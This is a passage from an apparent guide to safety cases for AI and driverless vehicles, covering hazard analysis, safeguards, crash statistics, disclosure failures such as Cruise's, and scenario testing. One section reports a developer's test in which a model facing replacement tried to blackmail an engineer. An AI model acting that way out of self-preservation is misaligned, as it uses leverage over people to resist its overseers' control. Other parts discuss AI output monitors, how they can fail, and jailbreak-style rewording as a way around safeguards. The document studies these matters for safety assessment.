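The results of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) depend on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) applied STPA to diagnostic software and found 12 unsafe commands and 22 scenarios that could lead to losses. The analysis deliberately excluded poor data and errors in the algorithm, so a hospital would need to analyse those separately. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) extends the method to the training process and to functions inside the model, which finds more hazards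 but makes the analysis slower and more complex.

No single method is enough for a system like the taxi. STPA is a good way to begin, because it can expose a bad design before anyone has built the parts. Fault trees and FMEA are more useful later, for checking equipment whose failures engineers understand.

### A safeguard that caused a crash

On 28 October 2021, a Pony.ai test car in driverless mode hit a street sign in Fremont, California, after turning right. Nobody was hurt. Pony.ai, which develops driverless vehicles, explained the cause in a report to the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022).

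The driving software was running a diagnostic check on the car's location. Computers store many fractions only approximately, so two calculations of the same quantity can differ in their last digits. In many programming languages, 0.1 plus 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3. A rare combination of conditions produced a harmless discrepancy of this sort, but the check treated it as a location error and shut down the driving system while the car was moving. The car's momentum carried it into the sign less than 2.5 seconds later. At 30 km/h, a car travels about 20 metres in 2.5 seconds.

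Pony.ai corrected the code that evening and updated all three affected systems the next day. California suspended the company's driverless testing permit in December, according to Insurance Journal (2022).

This was a software fault by the usual classification, but it was in a safeguard. An FMEA team might have listed a false alarm from the location check and still scored it as minor, assuming that shutting down is safe. An STPA team would ask when a shutdown would itself be dangerous, and one obvious answer is in the middle of a turn.

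The recall report's remedy was to make the check interpret rounding errors correctly. The report describes no change to what the car does after a shutdown, so a real location error at the same point in the turn could have had the same result, unless the company dealt with that separately.

### How a safeguard earns credit

Listing a safeguard next to a hazard does not show that the safeguard reduces the risk. A safeguard should count only if it is independent of the hazard, has enough capacity, acts in time and has worked in realistic tests.

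Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft safeguard that was not independent of the failure it was meant to handle. A ventilation system was supposed to clear smoke if a lithium-ion battery malfunctioned. When a battery did malfunction in 2013, the unit that powered the ventilation also shut down, and smoke could not escape properly.

A safeguard must have enough capacity and respond fast enough for the worst case it has to handle. If a remote assistance team can answer five vehicles at once, the developer cannot rely on it in the safety case for a sixth. Even a skilled remote worker could not have prevented the Pony.ai crash if they took ten seconds to understand the scene.

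Test results limit how much risk reduction a developer can claim for a safeguard. If the safeguard works in all 30 independent, realistic trials, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 10% of the time. That supports a claim that it reduces the risk tenfold. A claim of a hundredfold reduction would need about 300 trials without a failure.

Some AI systems have a monitor that checks the model's output and takes over if the output looks wrong. Habli and colleagues describe one that stops a drone's AI from making sudden large changes of direction. Engineers can specify in advance what counts as too large a change. An image classifier is much harder to monitor because the system has no correct answer to check its output against. A monitor that used a second classifier with similar training data might make the same mistakes, such as missing a pedestrian.

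Removing a hazard is usually better than adding a safeguard against it. Of the radiotherapy studies that Hindmarsh and colleagues reviewed, 62% recommended new or changed procedures and 54% recommended extra checks, but very few proposed redesigning the process to remove the source of an error. Most of the measures added work for staff. Hospitals often can't change a supplier's equipment or software, so much of the responsibility for better safeguards falls on the supplier.

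### People as safeguards

Human oversight is the most common safeguard for AI in medicine and administration, and it needs the same scrutiny as any other. The reviewer may be too busy to check the output or have no way of telling that it is wrong. They may also distrust the software so much that they ignore good advice, or show automation bias, accepting its suggestions too readily.

Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias in a 2023 experiment published in *Radiology*. They asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. A wrong suggestion can therefore strongly influence even an expert, but the experiment did not measure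 how often hospital software gives one.

The effect on patients depends on whether people and software make the same mistakes. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* covers three AI services that looked for brain bleeds in routine practice. They missed 15 of 580, 11 of 238 and 19 of 283 bleeds, or about 4% overall, but also found some that radiologists had missed. If a radiologist independently missed 5% of bleeds, the radiologist and the software would both miss only about 0.2%. If the radiologist started to skim every scan the software didn't flag, that figure would rise towards 4%, and most of the benefit of having two readers would disappear.

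To keep clinicians alert, Hagiwara and colleagues suggest warning them when two methods of explaining the software's answer disagree. They tested the idea on 40 skin images with two methods that highlight the areas that influenced the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement averaged 0.13, with little variation, and they counted anything up to 0.4 as low. A warning based on that measure would appear for nearly every image, and clinicians would soon ignore it. Their other measure, which compares the concepts behind an answer, averaged 0.70 and might distinguish difficult cases better. They have not yet tested the interface with clinicians, so a safety case could not rely heavily on it.

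### Why stopping is not always safe

When a driverless vehicle cannot continue, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. The name is a little misleading because the risk depends on where the vehicle stops. A parking space is usually fine, but a railway crossing or the entrance to a fire station is not. According to the California State Assembly, San Francisco officials reported in 2023 that some unplanned stops had blocked traffic lanes for hours.

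Moving again can also be dangerous. In October 2023, a Cruise vehicle hit a pedestrian, stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet. A self-driving vehicle therefore needs enough information about its surroundings to decide whether to stay or move, when some of its equipment may have failed.

California's 2026 rules require manufacturers to describe how their vehicles reach a minimal risk condition. For vehicles without a driver, they must also explain how the vehicle makes a controlled stop if a system failure prevents it from reaching that condition. When a vehicle becomes immobilised, the manufacturer must report whether it stopped on rail tracks or blocked emergency services. These reports should help regulators check manufacturers' claims about safe stopping.

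Other kinds of AI have the same problem in different forms. If the brain-scan software stops, radiologists can go back to reading scans in order of arrival. If a benefits office responds to a computer fault by suspending payments, claimants may be unable to buy food. It may be safer to keep paying until a person has checked their claims.

### How safe is safe enough?

Even good safeguards leave some risk, and regulators use different tests to decide whether it is acceptable.

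The British test is whether risk is as low as reasonably practicable, and the Health and Safety Executive's 2001 guidance adds upper and lower limits. The guidance treats a risk of death above about one in 10,000 a year as generally intolerable for members of the public, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. The test encourages improvement because a new, safer option can make an existing design unacceptable. Its weakness is that the company usually knows far more than the regulator about what a safeguard would cost.

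Another test compares the system with a competent human. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the benchmark at careful and competent drivers. This is stricter than using the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or tired. The public can easily understand this test, but accident statistics don't identify which drivers are careful and competent. Other systems may be compared with current practice. Habli and colleagues describe a satellite wildfire detector that had to raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averaged 52 a month.

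International vehicle standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and California uses similar wording. This definition lets a regulator object to a particular danger even when the overall record is good. It also leaves companies uncertain about what they have to prove, because what counts as unreasonable depends on society's values.

The same taxi fleet can pass one test and fail another. Suppose a fleet seriously injures eight people a year where careful human drivers would injure ten, so it passes the comparison with human drivers. An extra sensor would prevent two of the eight injuries at a cost of £1 million a year. If preventing each injury is worth £250,000, the sensor costs twice its benefit and would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under the British test, the company would still have to show that paying double was grossly disproportionate to justify leaving the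 sensor out, and a regulator might not accept that. If five of the eight victims were wheelchair users whom a human driver would have seen, a regulator could also call that risk unreasonable despite the lower total.

Comparing a system with humans sets a useful minimum, but on its own it would let a company leave easy improvements undone. Pony.ai removed its rounding error in one evening. Once the company knew about the error, a good average safety record could not have justified leaving it in.

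## How does a safety case differ from marketing material?

Marketing can be accurate and still be useless to a regulator. A self-driving car company's claim of "millions of miles of experience" may be true, but it leaves out where the cars drove, which software they used and how often they crashed. A safety case has to include those details because its reader can reject it.

Six questions help to tell the two apart:

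1. Does the claim name a use? "Safe to carry passengers on city streets in Phoenix" does, and "the future of safe travel" does not.
2. Could any result show the claim to be false? "Safety is our priority" is compatible with any accident record.
3. Does the document include bad results, or only good ones?
4. Does it give its methods and denominators? Ten crashes would be a good record over 100 million miles and a terrible one over 10,000.
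5. Does a named person answer for it?
6. Can someone independent check it?

An advertisement can fail these tests and still be honest, but it becomes a problem when a company offers it, or an official accepts it, as evidence of safety.

### Voluntary self-assessments

In 2017, NHTSA published *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, guidance that invited developers of driverless vehicles to write safety self-assessments. It suggested 12 subjects, including the operating domain, cybersecurity, crash protection and how the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition. The list is much like California's 14 elements. But NHTSA told companies that they did not have to submit an assessment and that it would not approve or reject any it received.

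A developer can therefore cover all 12 subjects by describing its processes, for example by saying that it tests in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads, without giving any results. Most assessments name a use, because the operating domain is one of the 12 subjects. But they tend to omit bad results and denominators, and the guidance doesn't make any individual answerable for the contents.

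The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, criticised this arrangement after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. It recommended that NHTSA require companies testing on public roads to submit the assessments, and that the agency evaluate them. One of the board's investigators said that some assessments contained useful detail and others read like marketing brochures.

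In the companies' defence, NHTSA had asked for something the public could read. A short description of where a vehicle operates and how to stop it is useful to a local fire chief, but it can't replace an argument that the vehicle is safe.

### Waymo's 82% figure

Safety statistics can provide much better evidence. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

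In its public calculation, Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars, against 3.77 for human drivers. Over the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026, that is about 182 crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,023. The count includes crashes that other drivers caused.

Waymo compares its taxis with people driving passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most, since some streets are riskier than others. The comparison is with the average driver, so the figure does not show that a Waymo meets Britain's stricter standard of a careful and competent driver. Waymo explains that the crash rate of sober, attentive people is hard to calculate because nobody records how many miles they drive.

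Waymo also raises the human figure, which is based on police reports, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%. The reduction is smaller but still large, so the main conclusion does not depend on the estimate.

Confusing crashes with crashed vehicles could do more damage. US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3 figure. A critic who used 1.9 instead would make a fleet with an average crash rate look about 75% more dangerous than it was.

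Waymo lets other people check its work by publishing its mileage by area and the identification numbers of the crashes it counted, which researchers can match with NHTSA's records. In its release notes, it also explains how it handled a change in NHTSA's reporting rules in June 2025 (Waymo, 2025).

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, close to Waymo's own result. For all crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police, the reduction was 68%. That reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the data covered few miles, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

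This check is limited because the researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would report, and they relied on Waymo for the mileage. In *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS announcement, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) describe differences in crash reporting as a major obstacle to such comparisons. Other companies do not disclose their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

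Waymo's figure is good evidence that its taxis have been in far fewer injury crashes on these cities' streets than local drivers would have been over the same distance. It does not cover freeways or snow, which is rare in these cities. It is also weak evidence about the latest software. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that the cars may have changed since they drove many of those miles. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total and that smaller samples give less certain results. Waymo's points are fair, but a version released last week would have contributed almost nothing to the average.

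Waymo uses its safety case to judge whether its taxis are safe enough, and completes it before releasing a new version. It uses the crash record afterwards as a check, and does not offer the 82% figure as proof that the taxis are safe enough.

### How many clean miles are enough?

A newer company may have no injury crashes to report and advertise its perfect record. A simple formula shows how much that record proves.

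Suppose a fleet averages *r* crashes per mile, and crashes happen independently. The chance of driving *n* miles without a crash is e^(−*rn*), where e is about 2.718. This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so if the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, the chance of a crash-free record would be below 5%. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the rate.

| Miles without an event | 95% upper bound | Comparison |
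|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 60 per million miles | 16 times the human injury-crash rate in Waymo's comparison |
| 800,000 | 3.75 per million miles | About the same as that human rate |
| 240 million | 1.25 per 100 million miles | About the US average rate of road deaths |

Some stages of autonomous vehicle testing in California require at least 50,000 miles of driving. A vehicle that covers that distance without incident could still be many times more dangerous than a human driver, because 50,000 clean miles is only enough to rule out a very bad vehicle.

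Kalra and Paddock (2016) introduced this argument to the debate on driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Using the lower US death rate of 2013, they calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take billions of miles. They concluded that developers would need other methods besides test driving to establish safety.

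Fleets are much larger now, and Waymo has passed 240 million miles. But the formula only works for a record with no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. One death, even if the taxi was not at fault, raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the distance needed to about 380 million miles. Waymo does not publish a separate result for deaths because it has not yet driven far enough for that result to be statistically reliable.

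Large fleets also collect this evidence too late to help in deciding whether to launch. A safety case written before deployment has to rely mainly on design analysis, simulation and scenario tests, which the developer must later check against the road record.

### Why an average can hide a fleet-wide failure

On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo from running driverless cars on freeways. Six days earlier, three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. In a separate incident, another Waymo car had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The DMV called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety", Sataua reports. Similar incidents in May had led to restrictions and changes, and Waymo had gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

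Waymo said the latest incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not have counted in its injury-crash figures even if those figures covered freeways. The taxis can have an excellent crash record and still be unsafe near road workers.

Cars that run the same software can make the same mistakes. If one person misreads a sign, the drivers behind may still read it correctly, but a fleet may send one car after another into the same closure. The 3/*n* formula assumes independent events, so it is unsuitable for a fault that affects hundreds of cars at once.

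Miles may also be the wrong thing to count. Suppose a fleet has driven 200 million miles and experienced three citywide power cuts, all without harm. Miles driven at other times provide almost no evidence about the risk during a power cut, so the fleet has only three observations of that risk. Even if each power cut had a 63% chance of causing harm, the fleet would still have about a 5% chance of getting through all three safely.

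An average over many miles can also hide a disaster. If a software fault caused 100 injury crashes in Waymo's fleet in one night, the fleet's total injury crashes would rise from about 182 to 282, and the company could still truthfully advertise 72% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A safety case therefore needs separate claims about events that could affect the whole fleet, with tests designed for them.

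### What Cruise told officials

Public statistics are only as reliable as the incident reports behind them. When Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, reported its worst crash to federal regulators, it left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its sensors failed to detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

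The law firm Quinn Emanuel later investigated what the company had told officials, and Cruise (2024) published the firm's report. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. The company planned to play a 45-second video, split into nine panes, and let it "speak for itself". Employees did not mention the dragging in most briefings because they expected officials to see it and ask questions. Internet problems probably prevented officials from seeing the video clearly or completely in three meetings. The city's police, fire and transport departments did see the whole video, and Cruise employees said they discussed the dragging with them.

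This would not have been a good way to report a crash even with a perfect connection, because Cruise gave its regulators evidence without an explanation and relied on them to find the worst part themselves.

During the video call with NHTSA, the part that showed the dragging did not play. That afternoon, Cruise sent the agency a written report that was supposed to describe the crash and what happened after it, but the report omitted the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the omission in its next report, ten days after the crash, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

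The DMV said it had seen only part of the video and had learned about the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel could not establish which version Cruise had shown the DMV. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides, received the video on 19 October in response to a data request. A CPUC staff member said in a sworn declaration that Cruise had never offered to share it before then, but Cruise employees told Quinn Emanuel that the commission had declined an offer to see it.

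Journalists saw a shorter video that stopped just before the taxi hit the woman. Cruise was trying to correct false reports that its car had caused the original collision, but the correction left out what the car did next.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. According to The Drive's *GM’s Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K*, Cruise published a post that day about "proactively sharing information" with the authorities, but the CPUC considered the post misleading and Cruise later removed it.

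In 2024, Cruise paid the CPUC a fine of $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 for each of 15 days without a full account (Claims Journal, 2024). It had first offered $75,000 (IoT World Today, *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response*). NHTSA also fined it $1.5 million that year for incomplete reports (*Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year’s pedestrian crash*, 2024). In November, Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for giving NHTSA a false record. Prosecutors deferred the charge for three years on condition that the company cooperated, ran a safety compliance programme and reported on it annually. The fines came to about $2.1 million, which is small for a company backed by General Motors. Losing the permit did far more harm to the business, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work that December.

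Whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone depends partly on which communication is considered. Cruise emphasised that the law firm Quinn Emanuel had found the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators in the spoken briefings. The firm had worked for Cruise and General Motors and had not interviewed the regulators. Cruise later accepted responsibility, in an agreement with prosecutors, for submitting a false written report with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation.

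### Tesla and the case for confidentiality

Cruise failed to give its regulators information they needed, while the dispute over Tesla has been about what the public can see. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold some fields in crash reports, including the software version and the written account of what happened. Tesla had the accounts of its 2025 robotaxi crashes in Austin withheld, while Waymo generally let NHTSA publish its own.

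Without the account of a crash, a reader may know that the car was moving at low speed but not whether it reversed into a post or another driver hit it at a red light. Outside researchers cannot check the company's explanation or look for a pattern, though NHTSA can still read Tesla's full reports and check them.

In a 2025 court case, Tesla argued for keeping crash records secret because competitors could use them to compare how well different versions of its hardware and software performed. Other companies could make similar arguments about test methods that took them years to develop. Crash accounts may also identify injured people, and details of a security weakness could help an attacker. Some safety specialists also worry that employees will write less candidly if they expect every document to appear in the news.

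These are good reasons to remove particular details but weaker reasons to withhold the whole account, because a sentence such as "the car turned left and hit a parked van" reveals little about how the software works. An independent assessor could examine the confidential parts and publish a conclusion. It is harder to say whether companies should have to publish entire safety cases.

### Model reports from AI developers

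Developers of large AI models usually publish a report, often called a model card or system card, with each major release. The idea comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which proposed short documents stating a model's intended uses, how its developers tested it and how well it performed for different groups of people.

Some of these reports disclose bad results. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described a test in which the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. The model learned from emails that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In one version of the test, it tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs. The system card also reported that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, had advised against releasing an early version of the model.

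A marketing department would not normally volunteer either result, but a hospital still could not use them to decide whether the model could safely summarise patients' records. Anthropic designed the blackmail scenario to leave the model few other options, so the 84% is not an estimate of how often it would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. The developer also decides how much time and access outside testers get, which limits how independent their check can be.

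The 3/*n* formula applies to model tests too. If a model refuses all 1,000 dangerous requests in a test, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%. If people send it a million similar requests a day, up to 3,000 dangerous answers a day would be consistent with that perfect score. This bound assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones, but people trying to defeat the safeguards will look for different wording.

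The hospital could use a model report as evidence in its safety case, but it would still have to test the model on its own records and decide who is responsible for the result.

### When misleading claims break the law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers both advertisements and statements to regulators. It allows ministers to reserve words for vehicles the government has authorised as self-driving. A company would commit an offence if it used a reserved word to sell a car with ordinary driver assistance, or if its marketing was likely to make drivers think a car could safely drive itself when it could not. The rules are there because a driver who believes such an advertisement may stop watching the road.

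The Act also makes it an offence for companies running authorised vehicles to give the authorities false or misleading safety information, or to withhold information they must provide. The maximum sentence is higher if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Prosecutors can also charge the person the company nominated to answer for the information, which gives the test about a named person some legal force. Such a law would clearly apply to a report like the one Cruise sent NHTSA. The government is bringing the Act into force in stages and planned to finish in 2027.

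The United States has mostly relied on general consumer law. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, meaning its summaries almost never contained serious invented information. Even if reviewers found no serious errors, they would have had to check about 300,000 summaries to support that figure.

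The attorney general alleged that Pieces's accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have misled hospitals. The company denied breaking the law, and the settlement included no fine. Pieces agreed that if it advertised such figures again, it would explain what they meant and how it had calculated them, or have an independent auditor support them.

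## How is a scenario test designed and scored?

A developer cannot drive the hundreds of millions of miles needed for a convincing crash record before launch, so it has to create dangerous situations deliberately. A scenario is a described sequence of events and conditions in which testers observe how the system behaves. For example, a simulator can produce thousands of encounters overnight in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, an event that a test car may not meet for months.

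The international standard for this work is ISO 34502 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022). Japan proposed it, and the country's industry ministry describes the steps in *New International Standard Issued for the Scenario-Based Safety Evaluation Framework* (METI, 2022). Developers set safety targets, choose the range of conditions to test and identify the critical scenarios within that range. They then run the tests and compare the results with the targets. If the system misses a target, they review its design and start again.

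The standard covers only limited-access highways and leaves out misuse, cybersecurity and the way people interact with the system. A city taxi company can use the method but has to supply its own scenarios.

### From a hazard to a test

Suppose a hazard analysis finds that a parked vehicle can hide a pedestrian until it is too late for a taxi to stop. Germany's PEGASUS project, a publicly funded effort to standardise the testing of automated driving, describes scenarios at three levels. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) defines these levels.

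A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van into the path of a taxi. Programmers, road engineers and safety staff can all discuss it and suggest variations. A logical scenario turns the description into parameters with ranges and, where data exist, records how often each value occurs. A concrete scenario has one value for every parameter, so a simulator can run it and another tester can repeat it. It becomes a test case when the tester adds the expected behaviour, in this example that the taxi stops before it reaches the pedestrian's path.

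In this invented logical scenario, the pedestrian always appears when the taxi is 20 metres away.

| Parameter | Range, in five steps |
|---|---|
| Taxi's speed | 20 to 40 km/h |
| Road surface | Dry to very wet |
| Light | Daylight to an unlit street at night |
| Pedestrian's speed | 1 to 3 metres per second |
| Pedestrian's height | 1 to 1.8 metres |
| Gap between the van and the taxi's path | 0.5 to 2.5 metres |

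Scenarios can come from experts or from recorded traffic, according to *A Needle in a Haystack* (2021). Experts can imagine events that no camera has recorded, while recordings show how fast people actually walk. PEGASUS provides a checklist of six layers, given in *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021): the road's shape, fixed infrastructure, temporary changes, moving objects, the weather and other surroundings, and digital information such as maps. The table above omits temporary changes and maps, so a reviewer might ask what happens when roadworks push the taxi closer to the van.

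A benefits office could use the same three levels. It might start with "a claimant changes jobs twice in a month" and then vary the dates, the wages and the order in which employers report them.

### How 25 runs can stand in for 15,625

Six parameters with five values each give 5⁶, or 15,625, concrete scenarios. That is few enough to run in a simulator but too many for a closed course. With 12 parameters, the number rises to about 244 million.

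Pairwise testing reduces the number of runs by requiring only that every pair of values from two different parameters appears together in at least one run. With six parameters of five values each, there are 15 ways to choose two parameters and 25 combinations of values for each choice, which makes 375 pairs. Each run covers 15 pairs, so covering them all takes at least 25 runs.

A simple rule achieves this minimum. The tester numbers each parameter's values from 0, the safest, to 4, the most dangerous. In each run, the taxi's speed has value *a* and the road surface has value *b*. The other four parameters take the remainders when *a* + *b*, *a* + 2*b*, *a* + 3*b* and *a* + 4*b* are divided by five. The 25 possible choices of *a* and *b* give 25 runs, which together contain each of the 375 pairs exactly once.

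The weakness is that some failures need three conditions at once. Suppose the taxi starts to brake half a second after the pedestrian appears, or one second after if the street is unlit. It slows by 5 metres per second per second on the wettest road, and by 7.5 to 8.5 on the other four surfaces. Its stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/(2*d*), where *v* is its speed before braking, *t* the delay and *d* the rate of braking.

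| Speed | Road | Light | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | Very wet | Lit | 17.9 metres |
| 40 km/h | Dry | Unlit | 18.4 metres |
| 35 km/h | Very wet | Unlit | 19.2 metres |
| 40 km/h | Very wet | Unlit | 23.5 metres |

Only the last combination needs more than the 20 metres available, and in that case the taxi would cross the pedestrian's path at about 21 km/h. If light is the third parameter in the rule, the run with the top speed and the wettest road has *a* + *b* = 8, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. That run therefore uses the second-darkest setting, and the taxi passes all 25 tests, although it would fail 125 of the full 15,625.

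A similar arrangement covers every group of three values in 125 runs and would catch this failure, although it could miss one that needed four conditions. Neither set tests values between the steps or a parameter that nobody listed. Menzel and colleagues make the related criticism that combinatorial methods produce test cases systematically but provide no meaningful measure of how much the tests have covered.

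### Searching for failures

A tester can learn more from the 25 runs by recording how much room the taxi had to spare. Among the runs it passed, the closest it came to failing was at 40 km/h on the dry, unlit street, with 1.6 metres left. There are 24 ways to change one setting in that run, and one of them, a very wet road, produces the failure, so a search that starts there and changes one setting at a time would find it within 24 more runs.

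Researchers have automated this kind of search with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Cho and Behl (2020), in *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a program for making a simulated self-driving car fail. The program learned to fill the scene with dense fog, which disabled the car's perception software and made the car stop mid-drive.

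A search shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen on the road. To estimate how often, the tester can use importance sampling, which means oversampling rare conditions and then correcting for this by weighting each run. The weight is the frequency of the run's conditions in real traffic divided by their frequency in the test.

Suppose top speed, a very wet road and an unlit street coincide in one of every 10,000 real encounters of this kind. The tester uses those settings in 500 of 1,000 simulated runs, and the taxi hits the pedestrian in 100 of them. In the other 400, she has stopped or is not yet in its path. The raw collision rate of 10% would badly overstate the risk. Each run with those settings has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002, so the 100 collisions count as 0.02 of a collision in 1,000 runs, a corrected rate of one in 50,000.

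The correction depends on the accuracy of the traffic data. If the three conditions actually coincide in one encounter in 1,000, the risk is ten times higher. The correction also cannot make up for too few tests of ordinary encounters. The taxi had no collisions in the 500 ordinary runs, but by the 3/*n* formula its failure rate in ordinary encounters could still be as high as 0.6%, or 300 times the corrected estimate. The safety case would need many more ordinary runs, or a separate argument that ordinary encounters are safe.

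### An experiment with 190 million tests

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, applied this method to whole stretches of traffic. They first simulated a self-driving car on 400 metres of two-lane highway, among cars that behaved like recorded human drivers. They needed 190 million of these tests to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

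They then trained a neural network to control the surrounding cars. Those cars drove normally most of the time, but at selected moments one of them might cut in or brake in front of the car under test. They trained the network only on moments when a crash was a realistic possibility, discarding more than 99% of the data, because uneventful driving had dominated the data in earlier attempts. With this traffic, the team reached the same precision in an average of 91,000 tests, about 2,100 times fewer.

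Feng and colleagues found a raw crash rate of 3.21 per 1,000 tests in hostile traffic, against 1.58 per 10 million in ordinary traffic. Reporting the first figure as the car's crash rate would have overstated it by a factor of about 20,000. They weighted each crash by how likely human drivers were to make the same moves, and the two estimates then agreed within the precision of the experiment. The hostile tests also produced roughly 10,000 crashes to study, compared with about 37 from a far larger number of ordinary tests.

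Finally, they drove a real car on two test tracks while feeding its software simulated traffic. The estimates reached the required precision after about 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. Ordinary testing would have needed more than 20 million tests on each.

The saving is impressive, but the ordinary traffic was also simulated, so the agreement between the two estimates doesn't prove that either is right for a real road. The experiment varied only the road layout and the surrounding vehicles, so it could not have revealed the taxi's failure on a wet, unlit street, though Feng and colleagues suggest that weather could be added with enough data.

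Others have continued this work. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses the same learning method to generate adaptive test environments. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) adds a "risk field", a map of the danger around the car, because crashes are too rare for a learning program to learn much from them.

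### Where to run the tests, and whether to trust the simulator

PEGASUS runs regular scenarios in simulation and takes critical ones to test courses, according to *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance* (2018). For the taxi, that means thousands of simulated pedestrians and perhaps 30 runs on a closed course with a moving dummy. Nobody can ask a real pedestrian to step out in front of the car, but supervised service with a safety driver can reveal scenarios that the analysis missed. It can also check how often the known scenarios occur, since their weights depend on those frequencies.

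Simulated results are reliable only if the simulator is accurate enough. UN News (2026) reports that new United Nations rules for automated driving require virtual testing tools to meet strict credibility criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposed amendment from June 2026 that would also require manufacturers to document the purpose and limits of each set of simulation tools.

The basic check of a simulator is to run the same concrete scenarios on the track and in the simulator and compare the results. The tester should decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable. The comparison needs runs close to the point of failure, and engineers must not have used those runs to adjust the simulator.

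Suppose the taxi's stopping points in simulation and on the track differ by up to one metre. The simulated pass at 35 km/h on the very wet, unlit street had only 0.8 metres to spare, so the developer should repeat it on the track before counting it. In the simulated failure at 40 km/h, the taxi stopped 3.5 metres too late, far more than the one-metre difference could explain.

Testers should separately compare when the taxi detects the dummy and how hard it brakes, as well as where it stops. A simulator might make the taxi detect the dummy too early and brake too weakly, and these errors could cancel out on one road, giving the correct stopping point, but not on another.

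Simulated road users need checking too. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) fitted a published driver model to each of 3,279 recorded lane changes and then put it in the same situations. The model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of them, and in the rest it kept unrealistic safety margins. It was meant to help a self-driving car predict other drivers, but a simulator that used it to control traffic would be testing the car against unrealistic driving.

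Reducing a real event to a few parameters can also distort it. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) examines this by running the same driver models on recorded traffic events and on parameterized versions of those events.

### What counts as a pass

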